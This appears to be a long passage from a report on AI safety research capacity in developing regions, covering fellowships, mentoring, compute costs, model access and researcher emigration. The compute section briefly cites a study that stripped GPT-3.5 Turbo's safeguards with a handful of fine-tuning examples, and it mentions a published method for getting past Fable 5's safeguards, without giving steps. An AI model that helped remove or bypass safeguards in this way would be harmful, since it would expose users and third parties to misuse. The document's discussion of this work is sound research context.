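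Programmes in Asia are at an earlier stage. AI Safety Nepal designed the country's first fellowship as five weeks of in-person discussion in groups of five, led by experienced researchers and engineers. It planned to give the best three to five projects mentoring and compute afterwards. Apart's hackathon also reached the Asia-Pacific region through local organisers, as it did in Mexico. Neither provides the months of paid, supervised research that AISAR does.

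Two of Latin America's best-known programmes have closed: the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and Condor Camp, which began in Brazil to find talented students and later ran a camp in South Africa. Twenty-four people attended the South African camp in November 2024. Condor Camp reports that a third of them later applied for entry-level programmes, that all of these applicants passed the first screening, and that 8% of participants reached later stages. Participants also founded AI safety groups at two South African universities.

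Over the few days of the camp, the number of participants who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight, while the number worried about funding rose from five to ten. Perhaps they had learned how few paid places there were.

### Three ways to reach a mentor

Remote mentorship reaches the most people. SPAR, a part-time programme, has taken about 300 participants in a single round. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* sets the commitment at five to 20 hours a week, so people can keep a job or stay at university. AI Safety Camp forms online teams that spend three months on projects it has chosen in advance. Participants don't need a visa, and someone in Kathmandu can work with a specialist whom no local university could hire.

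Remote programmes work less well for people who need an income or a quiet place to work. A video call tends to cover only what the student thought to ask about, while a mentor at the next desk might notice that the student has spent three days on a problem with a five-minute solution. When the programme ends, the mentor has little reason to stay in touch unless the project succeeded.

Travelling to a main centre solves most of these problems. A fellow in Berkeley has peers, a salary during the fellowship and a good chance of meeting future employers, and doesn't have to explain to people at home why the subject matters. But some people can't get a visa or can't leave their family for three months. Travel also does little to create mentors elsewhere unless some fellows go home.

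Local senior staff can still be available the following year, which neither of the other arrangements offers. An AISAR scholar in Buenos Aires can go back to the same mentor after the scholarship ends, and the mentor may have a doctoral place to offer. A professor there also knows which local employers would value the work. But most universities have nobody to fill this role. If a good computer scientist who is new to AI safety agrees to mentor, the student and mentor may spend months on a question that specialists have already dropped, and the professor's reference may carry little weight abroad.

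The Cape Town programme combined all three. Fellows travelled there to work together with local research managers, while the specialists advised them from abroad. For a city with capable organisers but few senior safety researchers, this looks like the best compromise. It still depends on busy mentors abroad and would be hard to repeat in every capital. Over several years, a programme like this could replace some of those mentors with its own former fellows, much as the hospital in Ghana replaced its British tutors.

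### The case for starting small

In 2023 Renan Araujo, who had worked on Condor Camp in Brazil, warned against rushing to start AI safety projects in low- and middle-income countries. The public had just become interested in AI risk, and money was returning after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded the field. Araujo thought that officials and professors who first encountered AI safety through an amateurish project might stop listening to anyone who worked on it. He also thought new organisers might lower the quality of the debate, or spend money on talented people who would have found opportunities abroad anyway. Finally, he worried that training would help people get jobs making AI more powerful, as had happened to some acquaintances who emigrated for fellowships.

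Araujo advised organisers to start small, for example by teaching a few colleagues, and to ask experienced people for criticism early. Organisers should approach policymakers only once they had a record of good work. Araujo based this advice on personal experience and conversations with dozens of organisers, and acknowledged that moving faster might be better.

BAISH has followed roughly this path since its founding in 2024. It started with courses and workshops, then added research, and is only now planning a governance think tank to advise Argentine politicians. AI Safety México has moved faster, involving the Jalisco state government in a public event for complete beginners. Its organisers report that the government and several research centres have since shown interest. There is no sign yet that the event put officials off, although any who were unimpressed would be unlikely to say so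 publicly.

Some evidence from MATS counters the fear that safety programmes train people for jobs making AI more capable. Only one of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey was doing such work. Two more reported it later, which would bring the share to about 4%. Alumni who had left safety work may have been less willing to reply, and the line between safety work and making AI more capable is often unclear. A programme in Lagos or Manila could also have different results, because its graduates may have fewer safety jobs to choose from.

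### Nobody has a comparison group

Araujo's point about talented people who would have succeeded anyway remains unresolved. None of the programmes described here has published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 essay, describes a dataset Chris Clay assembled of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships. In January 2024 Clay asked publicly for someone to find out how many of them would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. The essay found no sign that anyone had done so.

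In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" can cover a wide range of likelihoods, and few people can say with confidence what they would have done otherwise. Kidd also argues that MATS mainly speeds up people already heading into the field. If so, a fair test would measure how much sooner or better they work, and a high employment rate among alumni is weak evidence of either.

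MATS already has much of what it would need to properly test its effect on participants. For summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. MATS could compare people just above and just below the cut-off, as the African doctoral fellowship could have done, if it also recorded who was later admitted from the waiting list and who joined another fellowship.

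A lottery would be more convincing. Kidd has discussed what MATS could learn from choosing some of its fellows at random. If, as MATS's own data suggest, applications explain at most a third of the differences in mentors' ratings, a draw among finalists with similar scores would sacrifice little quality. With ten places a year, Cape Town could not learn much alone, but several small programmes could hold similar draws and pool their results. They would have to pay someone to keep in touch with the applicants who were not chosen.

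## Access to computing power and to models

A fellow who goes home from Cape Town or Berkeley loses the programme's computing budget as well as its mentors. Whether they can continue their research depends mostly on the kind of experiment. Some safety tests cost only a few dollars, but training a large model costs millions, and an ordinary grant can't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

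### What different experiments cost

The cheapest experiments send questions to a released model over the internet. The model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its owner charges for each token, usually more for those the model writes than for those it reads:

cost = requests × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

Suppose a company charges $3 per million tokens its model reads and $15 per million it writes. A researcher sends 1,000 English requests of 100 tokens each and gets answers averaging 300 tokens. Reading the requests costs $0.30 and writing the answers costs $4.50, for a total of $4.80. Running the test five times on each of six similarly priced models would cost $144. Prices also tend to fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the price per token at a given level of performance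 dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

Paying people to label a model's answers costs much more than generating them. If three native speakers each spend a minute on every answer, labelling 1,000 answers takes 50 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $500, about 100 times the cost of generating the answers.

AI agents work through many steps on their own, so testing them uses far more tokens. If the model reads a million tokens per attempt, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost $3,000 for the reading alone.

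Studying a model's internals requires an open-weight model and chips with enough memory to hold it. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. That fits on gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090, which have 24 gigabytes. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026), a study of computing in Africa, describes these cards as adequate for fairly small AI research. A computer built around one costs a few thousand dollars. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, which requires several data-centre chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts this to 35 gigabytes but also alters the numbers the researcher wants to study.

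Further training of a small model is cheap too. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so training an eight-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens of new text takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion a second at its peak. At 30% of that speed, the run would take just under an hour and a half and cost about $14, even at $10 an hour. Updating every parameter takes much more memory than one chip has, so small teams usually leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added parameters.

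The low cost of fine-tuning helps attackers as well as researchers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undermined the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it further on as few as ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

Training a toy model from scratch, with 100 million parameters and two billion tokens of data, takes about four hours on the same A100. Researchers can use such models to watch a behaviour develop during training. Training a model people would want to use is far more expensive. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, would cost Brazil or Mexico $8 million to $14 million to train with H100 chips, the A100's successor, and $19 million to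 $32 million with A100s.

These cost estimates for Brazil and Mexico are probably too low. They cover hardware and electricity but not salaries, data or failed attempts, and they assume the chips run at 55% of their peak speed for months. The two totals are also almost identical, although the stated assumptions include a 16% import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico.

The table shows what a researcher could do with a $5,000 grant at the assumed prices above, excluding staff costs.

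| Experiment | What it needs | Approximate cost | Possible with $5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 English requests to six released models, five times each | Internet access and a way to pay | $144 | Yes |
| 100 agent tasks, ten attempts each | Internet access and a way to pay | $3,000 or more | Only just |
| Studying the internals of an eight-billion-parameter model | A 24-gigabyte graphics card | A few thousand dollars, once | Yes |
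| Further training of the same model | One data-centre chip for an hour or two | $14 a run | Yes |
| Training a toy model from scratch | One data-centre chip for about four hours | $40 a run | Yes |
| Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 | Hundreds or thousands of chips for months | $8 million to $32 million | No |
| Testing an unreleased model | The developer's permission | No market price | No |

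Most of the studies of African languages described earlier fall in the affordable rows. So do many studies of why models behave as they do, if the answer for a small model is still interesting.

### The same test in Amharic

Models split Amharic text into more tokens than the equivalent English text, so the same test can cost more in Amharic. The ratio depends on the model, and a team can measure it before writing a budget by counting the tokens in a few translated prompts.

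If the ratio is four, each of the 1,000 requests contains 400 tokens and each answer 1,200, so the cost of one run rises from $4.80 to $19.20. The full set of 30 runs costs $576 instead of $144. On a researcher's own computer, the longer text takes more time and memory rather than more money.

The ratio matters less for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in English regardless of the question's language, one run of the test costs $19.80 in English and $34.20 in Amharic, so the Amharic run costs 73% more rather than four times as much.

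Even researchers who can afford cloud computing may struggle to pay for it, because cloud companies generally ask for an internationally accepted bank card. Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data from 2021 that put credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa at 4.2% on average. Many more people there use mobile money, which lets them pay by phone without a bank account, but few cloud platforms accept it. A student may therefore have to borrow a supervisor's card to pay for a $20 experiment.

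Most providers also charge in dollars. Suppose an Ethiopian university awards a grant in birr worth $600, just enough for the 30 Amharic runs. If the birr then loses 30% of its value against the dollar, the grant pays for only 21 runs, before any conversion fees. Manouan and colleagues report that repeated devaluations in Nigeria and Ghana have raised the local cost of digital services in the same way. A fellowship or foreign partner can solve both problems cheaply by holding the money in dollars and giving researchers accounts that it pays for directly.

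### Where the chips are

The best-known map of computing power, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, divides the world into Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins built it from the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). In October 2023 they recorded every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose to use, and the Nvidia chips it offered. They also interviewed ten experts.

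Countries in the Compute North host chips suited to training AI models. Those in the Compute South host chips better suited to running finished models, and those in the Compute Desert have no public cloud chips for AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 in 30 countries offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI work uses. China had 27 and the United States had 22, for a combined 49, almost as many as the other 28 countries together.

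The labels reflect which GPUs a country's cloud regions contain, not how rich the country is. If the A100 and H100 count as training chips and the older V100 does not, 17 countries were in the North in 2023, including India. The 13 in the South included Switzerland and Taiwan as well as Brazil and South Africa. Norway, Finland and Belgium had cloud regions but no GPUs in them, so they were in the Desert with Malawi. A Norwegian researcher can simply rent a chip in another country.

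The census also counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a dozen GPUs counts the same as one with thousands. The census leaves out companies' private clusters, university supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. The experts thought American regions generally had more chips of any given type, so a full count would probably look even more unequal.

The three researchers repeated the exercise in 2025 with nine companies, which account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD. They found 132 AI-capable regions in 33 countries, 24 of which could support training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. Argentina, Chile and Peru had been in the 2023 count with the V100, so the 2025 count may no longer have included that chip. American companies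 ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder.

For many safety experiments, a chip's location hardly matters. Manouan and colleagues cite measurements in which round trips to a major cloud server took 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa, compared with 12 to 15 from Europe and North America. That delay wouldn't matter to someone running 1,000 test questions overnight. Location matters much more if the law requires data to stay in the country, as it might for a test of a medical chatbot on real patient records. Location also affects who can cut off the service, and so how independent a project can be.

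### Where the 5% figure comes from

The claim that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs is widely repeated. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Tsado and Lee say they analysed "compute usage data" for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that hosts data science competitions. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which works to bring computing power to Africa.

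The post reports that, of 11,000 people, 1% had GPUs at their workplace and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which provides free GPUs for limited periods. The post doesn't describe a questionnaire or indicate that anyone asked these people what their projects required or whether they had enough computing power.

The figure came from a count of the equipment that members of one network used, but later accounts presented it as stronger evidence, a measure of how many people across Africa had enough equipment. ITWeb Brainstorm, a South African technology magazine, called the count a "survey" and referred to "those polled". UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* applied the figure to all "African AI innovators".

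The true share could be higher or lower. Some Zindi members enter competitions to learn and may need only a laptop, and others may have used a university cluster for work that Zindi's records didn't capture. But Tsado and Lee say that most of the 4% could afford only about $1,000 a month, which would be too little for many projects. The figure is decent evidence that few members of a large African network had regular use of a GPU, but it isn't specific to safety researchers.

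Omotayo, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa*, asked 115 Africans who work on or study image analysis to choose the three greatest barriers from a list, with space to add others. They most often chose lack of funding, poor access to resources such as computing power, and a shortage of African datasets. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were students, and half came from East Africa.

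*Status of the Computing for Research in Africa* (Rahal, 2022) surveyed 175 people, mostly African physicists and physics students. Between 55% and 60% said their hardware, storage or networks were insufficient, and 54% said their mentoring was. About 12% could not use research software at all because they lacked computing resources. Some needed only a laptop. More than 73% wanted to use AI but lacked the information, training or computers to do so.

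A third survey, *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025), had 156 respondents in five countries, over half of them in Ghana. Students averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4 for how often they took part in AI coursework or research, roughly "occasionally". Financial barriers, poor infrastructure and weak communication about what was available held them back.

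All three surveys recruited volunteers through their organisers' networks, so the percentages may not hold for other researchers. But all three found that computing power is one of several shortages. Some of the physicists, for example, had never taken a course in using GPUs, so a free one would not have helped them.

### Unequal budgets and AI research assistants

The main centres offer researchers far more. MATS gave its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for compute, on top of a $5,000 monthly stipend. Even that is modest for a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a MATS fellow's monthly compute budget would last just over three days, and all the money spent on a fellow in Cape Town, including housing and staff, would last less than nine.

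OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its cost is lower. But usage appears to be rising quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day running AI agents, although the two figures may not use the same prices.

Much of this money now buys research assistance from AI agents, which write code, run experiments and look for errors. According to the same OpenAI report, in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents could greatly help researchers outside the main centres by supplying skills that are hard to find locally. A linguist in Kampala who can't program could ask an agent to write the code for a refusal test, and a student in Accra could get help with a memory error at any hour.

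AI agents that can do research could also make money matter more. When skilled people are the bottleneck, a well-funded team can grow only as fast as it can hire. If teams can pay for more agents instead, one with six times the budget may be able to try six times as many ideas.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the project. The first $50 of assistance can turn an idea into a working experiment, while a team that has already spent $2,000 that day may only get another variation for its next dollar. A researcher testing a model's refusals in Kiswahili needs the first kind of help and can often afford it. As prices fall, that researcher will be able to do more each year, whatever OpenAI spends. A small team is likely to fall further behind in a race to find a better training method, because there are thousands of variations to try.

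Researchers still need judgement when agents assist them. An agent told to repeat Dahir's Somali test without a label for unclear answers might carry out that flawed design perfectly and write up the result with attractive charts. Cheap agents could therefore make good mentors more valuable, because beginners will reach plausible but wrong results much sooner.

### Credits, clusters and older chips

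The quickest remedy is for a cloud company or a donor to give researchers credits. Tsado and Lee list several drawbacks. African users often have to wait for newer GPUs until customers elsewhere have finished with them, the credits can run out within months, and nobody local learns to install or maintain a cluster. The last two hardly matter for a short safety test, because a team that needs $600 of model access for six weeks can use its credits to finish the work and publish the results.

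Getting the credits may be harder, since many schemes are meant for businesses. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered six months of support, including cloud or GPU credits, to 20 established ventures and 100 early-stage ones. A researcher who only documents failures in another company's AI systems would be a poor fit for such a programme.

The main alternative to credits is to buy chips and share them. Tsado and Lee calculate that $1 million in credits would give ten start-ups five hours a day on an A100 for two years. They say the same money spent on chips in Africa could support 15 start-ups for ten hours a day over at least five years, which is at least 7.5 times as many hours in total.

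The comparison depends on a very high rental price. Five hours a day for $5,000 a month is about $33 an hour. Malagon and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $12,000, so 15 days of continuous rental at that hourly rate would cost as much as buying the chip. The rental figure therefore looks more like the price for a machine with several chips. If an A100 cost a quarter as much to rent, buying would provide less than twice as many hours as renting.

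How heavily the chips are used matters just as much. By Malagon and colleagues' assumptions, an A100 and the other equipment it needs cost about $15,600, plus at most $500 a year for electricity. Over three years, that comes to about 80 cents per hour of use if researchers use it 80% of the time, and about $6 if they use it 10% of the time. Neither figure includes the technician who keeps it running, and physicists in Rahal's survey complained of a lack of such technicians. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that declining training budgets leave GPUs in Africa underused. Power cuts are another problem. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, report that blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa.

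Sharing chips is the obvious way to keep them busy. The University of Cape Town has a university-scale computing initiative, and India's government subsidises chips nationally. *AI Talent in Africa*, from the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, proposes ten regional centres with subsidised GPUs for 5,000 developers a year. A larger pool has more users to keep the chips from sitting idle and can pay for proper technical staff. It also needs rules for whose work goes first, and a safety project could easily be ranked below one that promises a national language model.

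Commercial projects are much bigger. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in several countries at an estimated cost of $720 million, according to Manouan and colleagues. Whether this helps a doctoral student in Lagos will depend on the hourly price, the accepted forms of payment and any discount for universities. A safety programme could negotiate all three for its members.

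Existing African supercomputers are mostly old. South Africa's Lengau has 36 V100 chips, and a machine in Côte d'Ivoire has 24 K80s, a chip design from 2012. Manouan and colleagues compare them with Nvidia's DGX B200, a single unit rated at 72 to 144 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second), while Lengau is rated at about one. The comparison exaggerates the gap because supercomputers are generally rated using more precise arithmetic than AI machines. The gap is still very large, and some modern methods for speeding up language models do not run on the older chips.

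Old chips are a poor choice for training large models. Malagon and colleagues estimate that using A100s instead of H100s more than doubles the total cost because each A100, though cheaper, is about six times slower. Old chips are more practical for small experiments, where it matters little if a run takes all night instead of an hour. A V100 with enough memory can run an eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 test questions. A university that already owns such a machine should probably try it before asking for a new one.

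### Open-weight and restricted models

Open-weight models solve more of the access problem than any single chip purchase. A researcher can run one offline and keep the same version for years, without the risk that someone withdraws it halfway through a study. According to Epoch AI, models that run on consumer hardware trail the most advanced models by no more than a year. Gomes argues that open-weight models are one of the main ways for countries without large data centres to develop their own AI capacity.

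Open-weight models can't replace closed models completely. Findings from small open-weight models may not apply to the best commercial ones, as with the refusal gaps in African languages. Some dangers may also appear in the most capable systems months before an open-weight model can reproduce them.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards, so some people want to restrict the release of powerful ones. Gomes objects that restrictions without an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and proposes building security features into the chips themselves, backed by an international body. That would take years, and older chips without these features would remain in use. Meanwhile, a ban would do the most harm to researchers who have no other way to study a model's internals. A fair ban would at least give them supervised access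 to the restricted models.

Access to closed models can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not practically separate users by nationality. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so moving there would not have exempted a Kenyan researcher. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well.

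Two days before the order, someone published a method online for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic believed the order was a response to it. Finding such weaknesses is a normal part of safety research. Under an order like this, a foreign researcher who published one could lose access to the model that needed further testing.

The shutdown was not permanent. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced a new, generally available Fable with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model. This vetting is a sensible way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals while letting defenders study them. But an independent researcher such as Dahir has no organisation to apply through, and reviewers in California may find it hard to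 judge a small institute in Nairobi they have never heard of.

A company could reduce this problem by accepting a recommendation from a local university or regulator, or by letting applicants run supervised tests on the company's servers. Until then, a small team would be wise to build its long-term studies on downloaded models and use closed models for comparisons it could do without.

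## Emigration of trained researchers

A researcher in Nairobi who can't get computing power, access to the newest models or a job can sometimes move to a city that offers all three. Emigration is brain drain only if it leaves the country of origin with less capacity than it would otherwise have had. We can't tell whether that has happened just by counting departures, because more people may also train if they have a chance of a job abroad.

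### How emigration can raise capacity at home

Suppose a country has 1,000 young people who could become engineers. If none of them can emigrate, 10% train and the country gets 100 engineers. Then a richer country starts offering visas, and each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving. If the hope of a visa raises the number who train to 140, 28 leave and 112 stay, which is 12 more than before. If it raises the number to only 110, 22 leave and 88 stay.

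Let *p* be the chance that a trained person leaves, *e*(0) the share of people who train when nobody can leave, and *e*(*p*) the share who train when leaving is possible. The number of trained people who stay rises only if

*e*(*p*) × (1 − *p*) > *e*(0)

If *e*(0) is 10% and *p* is 20%, *e*(*p*) has to exceed 10% ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. The required increase grows quickly as more people leave.

| Chance of leaving | Increase in training needed to break even |
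|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Nursing in the Philippines is the best-known case of emigration increasing a country's supply of trained workers. Between 2000 and 2006 the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses, and 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), reports that 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines over the same period. Some would have trained anyway, but enrolment rose and fell with the supply of visas, which is hard to explain unless the prospect of emigrating drew people into nursing. The review's text gives a ratio of nine new nurses for each one who left, while the totals work out at about four. Both are far above the one-to-one ratio needed to replace those who left.

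When the United States relaxed its limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers, more Indians learned computer science. Batista and colleagues report that when migration opportunities raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10%, employment in India's IT industry grew by 5.8%.

In the Philippines, private colleges could add places quickly. But if a medical school admits 100 students a year whatever the demand, *e*(*p*) can't rise, and every doctor who leaves is a loss. In *The brain drain from developing countries*, Docquier (2014) gives this as the reason studies have found no such gain among doctors in sub-Saharan Africa. Batista and colleagues are less worried about African doctors, citing a study of 53 African countries in which emigration did not substantially reduce the number of doctors and nurses at home. But their co-author David McKenzie writes on a World Bank blog that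 a gain is much less likely where medical schools have fixed quotas.

Simulations for whole countries give less favorable results than the Philippine and Indian cases. Docquier reports that a country generally gains only if fewer than 15% to 20% of its skilled workers leave, and gains most when about 10% do. Of 108 developing countries, 20 gained and 88 lost. The gains, in countries including Brazil, China and India, were small compared with the large losses elsewhere. An earlier study of 127 countries, *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* (Beine, Docquier and Rapoport, 2008), also found that more countries lost than gained.

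The simulations depend on assumptions about how strongly students respond to the chance of emigrating. The studies in the *Science* review are better evidence because they measure that response directly, but most cover large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines. Batista and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ in small, poor or unstable countries, where people have fewer chances to train.

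### Do the conditions hold for AI safety?

According to Batista and colleagues, emigration is more likely to benefit the home country when jobs abroad pay much better but nobody can be sure of getting one, schools at home can expand, employers at home can use the people who stay, and emigrants keep in touch.

AI safety clearly meets the condition about pay and uncertainty. It only partly meets the condition about training, because an online introductory course can take more students but supervised research can't. More than 1,000 people applied for the ten places on the Cape Town fellowship described earlier. If the prospect of a job in London had attracted another 1,000, the programme would still have produced ten fellows.

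Rejected applicants may still have learned something useful. Someone in Nairobi who studies machine learning for six months to get into a fellowship, and is turned down, can use that skill at a bank or a start-up. The prospect of safety jobs abroad could therefore give Kenya more engineers without giving it any safety researchers.

The condition about local employers is the hardest to meet. A Filipino nurse who doesn't get a visa can work in a hospital in Manila, and an Indian programmer can work in Bangalore, but a safety researcher in Kampala may find no local post.

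The chance of leaving is probably high as well. According to Batista and colleagues, 18% of people from low-income countries with a bachelor's degree live in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. But among the 100 top scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, 62% live abroad. Selective fellowships look for people like those top scorers. If 62% of trained safety researchers left, a country would have to train more than 2.6 times as many as it wanted to keep.

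A small field may also lose people because others have left, as Docquier finds in small countries. When many skilled people leave a small country, its economy weakens, which gives the rest more reason to go. Docquier estimates that about half of developing countries with fewer than a million working-age adults are caught in this cycle, and that many of their emigrants would be better off at home if enough others stayed too.

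The same could happen in a city with five safety researchers. If three leave, the other two lose their co-authors and the people who check their work, and may soon follow, even if all five would have preferred to stay together. A funder who offers five posts at once might therefore keep more people than one who offers one post a year for five years.

### Keeping enough mentors

Losing a mentor also means losing the people that mentor would have trained. A simple example with hypothetical numbers shows how much this matters.

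Suppose each mentor in a country trains *g* people a year. A share *s* of them could become mentors, and a share *r* of those stay in the country. Each year a share *d* of the existing mentors leaves. Each mentor then produces *g* × *s* × *r* new mentors a year on average, so the total grows only if

*g* × *s* × *r* > *d*

If each mentor trains three people a year and 10% of them could become mentors, each mentor produces an average of 0.3 potential mentors a year. If 10% of mentors leave each year, the country needs to keep at least a third of these potential mentors to replace those who leave. The table starts with ten mentors.

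| Potential mentors who stay | Mentors who leave each year | Yearly change | Mentors after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | −1% | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | +5% | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | +14% | 37 |
| 50% | 20% | −5% | 6 |

Under these assumptions, persuading one mentor to stay adds as much to the total as persuading ten trainees, because only one trainee in ten would become a mentor. A programme with a small retention budget should probably spend it on people who already supervise students. It could also train its better graduates to supervise, since doubling *s* has the same effect as doubling *r* and doesn't require anyone to turn down a job abroad.

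The illustration is too optimistic in one respect, because a mentor can leave at short notice and training a replacement takes years. It also leaves out random variation, which matters a great deal when there are few mentors. If a country has two mentors and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within five years is 65%.

### How many trainees health programmes keep

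Some health programmes have lost few trainees to emigration. TDR, a UN-backed tropical disease research programme, funds master's degrees and doctorates for scientists from low- and middle-income countries. In *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries*, Halpaap, Vahedi and colleagues (2017) surveyed trainees who had graduated between 2000 and 2012 and found that only 4% had chosen to stay in a high-income country after their studies.

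TDR had selected people who were likely to go back. Applicants needed at least a year's work at an organisation in a low- or middle-income country and a contract promising them the same or an equivalent post afterwards. Of the 117 people who received the questionnaire, 29 had held grants specifically for scientists returning to their home institutions.

The survey may also have missed people who left. Only 77 of 304 trainees answered, and some of the rest may have had out-of-date email addresses, which is more likely for someone who has moved abroad. "Returning" meant going back to the same region of the world, so a Malawian who settled in South Africa would have counted as having returned. The 4% therefore shows that TDR's combination of selection and contracts can work, but it isn't a rate to expect from an ordinary scholarship.

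Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010), in *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, traced 261 graduates of two-year courses in Uganda and Zimbabwe on investigating disease outbreaks, and found that 223 (85%) were working in their home country. They used programme records instead of a survey, which avoids missing replies.

Retention was lower in the early cohorts, whose members had had more time to leave. In Zimbabwe, 11 of the first 26 trainees were still in the country, 11 were abroad and four had died, while all 39 graduates of the last four cohorts were still there. The difference was much smaller in Uganda, where 42 of the first 49 had stayed, compared with 94 of the last 98. If a programme's retention is high three years after graduation, it will probably fall later, although how far seems to depend heavily on the country.

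Mukanga and colleagues suggest several reasons so many stayed. The health ministries co-owned the courses and helped plan the graduates' careers. Trainees spent about three-quarters of their time in field placements, usually in a ministry department, where they met people who might later employ them. They also had at least two years' experience before they started, so many of them already had careers and families to keep them at home.

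A regional programme in Cape Town had similar success with doctors who treat children's kidney disease. McCulloch, Argent and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons learned from regional training of paediatric nephrology fellows in Africa* that all 27 fellows from other African countries went home for at least two years. Two later emigrated, one because of political instability and the other because of a partner's job. The fellows had learned to carry out dialysis with makeshift catheters and locally made fluid, so they could use their training in hospitals without the standard equipment. A safety fellowship could similarly teach people on open-weight models that they can run in their home countries.

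Training closer to home doesn't seem to hold people back, though the evidence is thin. TDR's survey included 41 Africans, of whom 15 had studied in high-income countries, 20 in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and six in their own country. Halpaap and colleagues found no difference in answers between those who had studied in rich countries and those who had studied in the region, but groups this small could have revealed only a large difference.

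Trainees with no post to return to may choose opportunities in Europe, as some did in the African Research Initiative for Scientific Excellence (ARISE), a programme with European Commission funding. *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees* (Mutua, Nakidde and Mukumbang, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 people connected with two ARISE projects, including eight trainees. Trainees at a strong university in an upper-middle-income country praised their supervision but had still chosen Europe. One had a job there and described a serious shortage of work in the same field in Africa. Another, a doctoral student, had chosen an opening in Europe, saying "The first instinct is always to survive", and thought that ARISE had ended up adding to Europe's research capacity.

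The other project's trainees already held junior university posts and had time off from teaching for research. One had published papers and won promotion to lecturer. This project was in a low-income country, where one might expect more people to leave, so the contrast suggests that a job at home can matter more than the country's wealth. Eight trainees are too few to show how common either outcome is.

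A safety fellowship could copy TDR by reserving some places for lecturers whose universities promise to take them back. In the mentor illustration, suppose 30% of lecturers could become mentors and 90% of those would stay, while 10% of other trainees could become mentors and 50% of those would stay. Each lecturer would then add 0.27 mentors on average, and each other trainee would add 0.05. Reserving every place for lecturers would be a mistake, though, because it would exclude students and independent researchers such as Dahir, who may have the best ideas but no employer to sign a contract.

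### AI researchers and American visas

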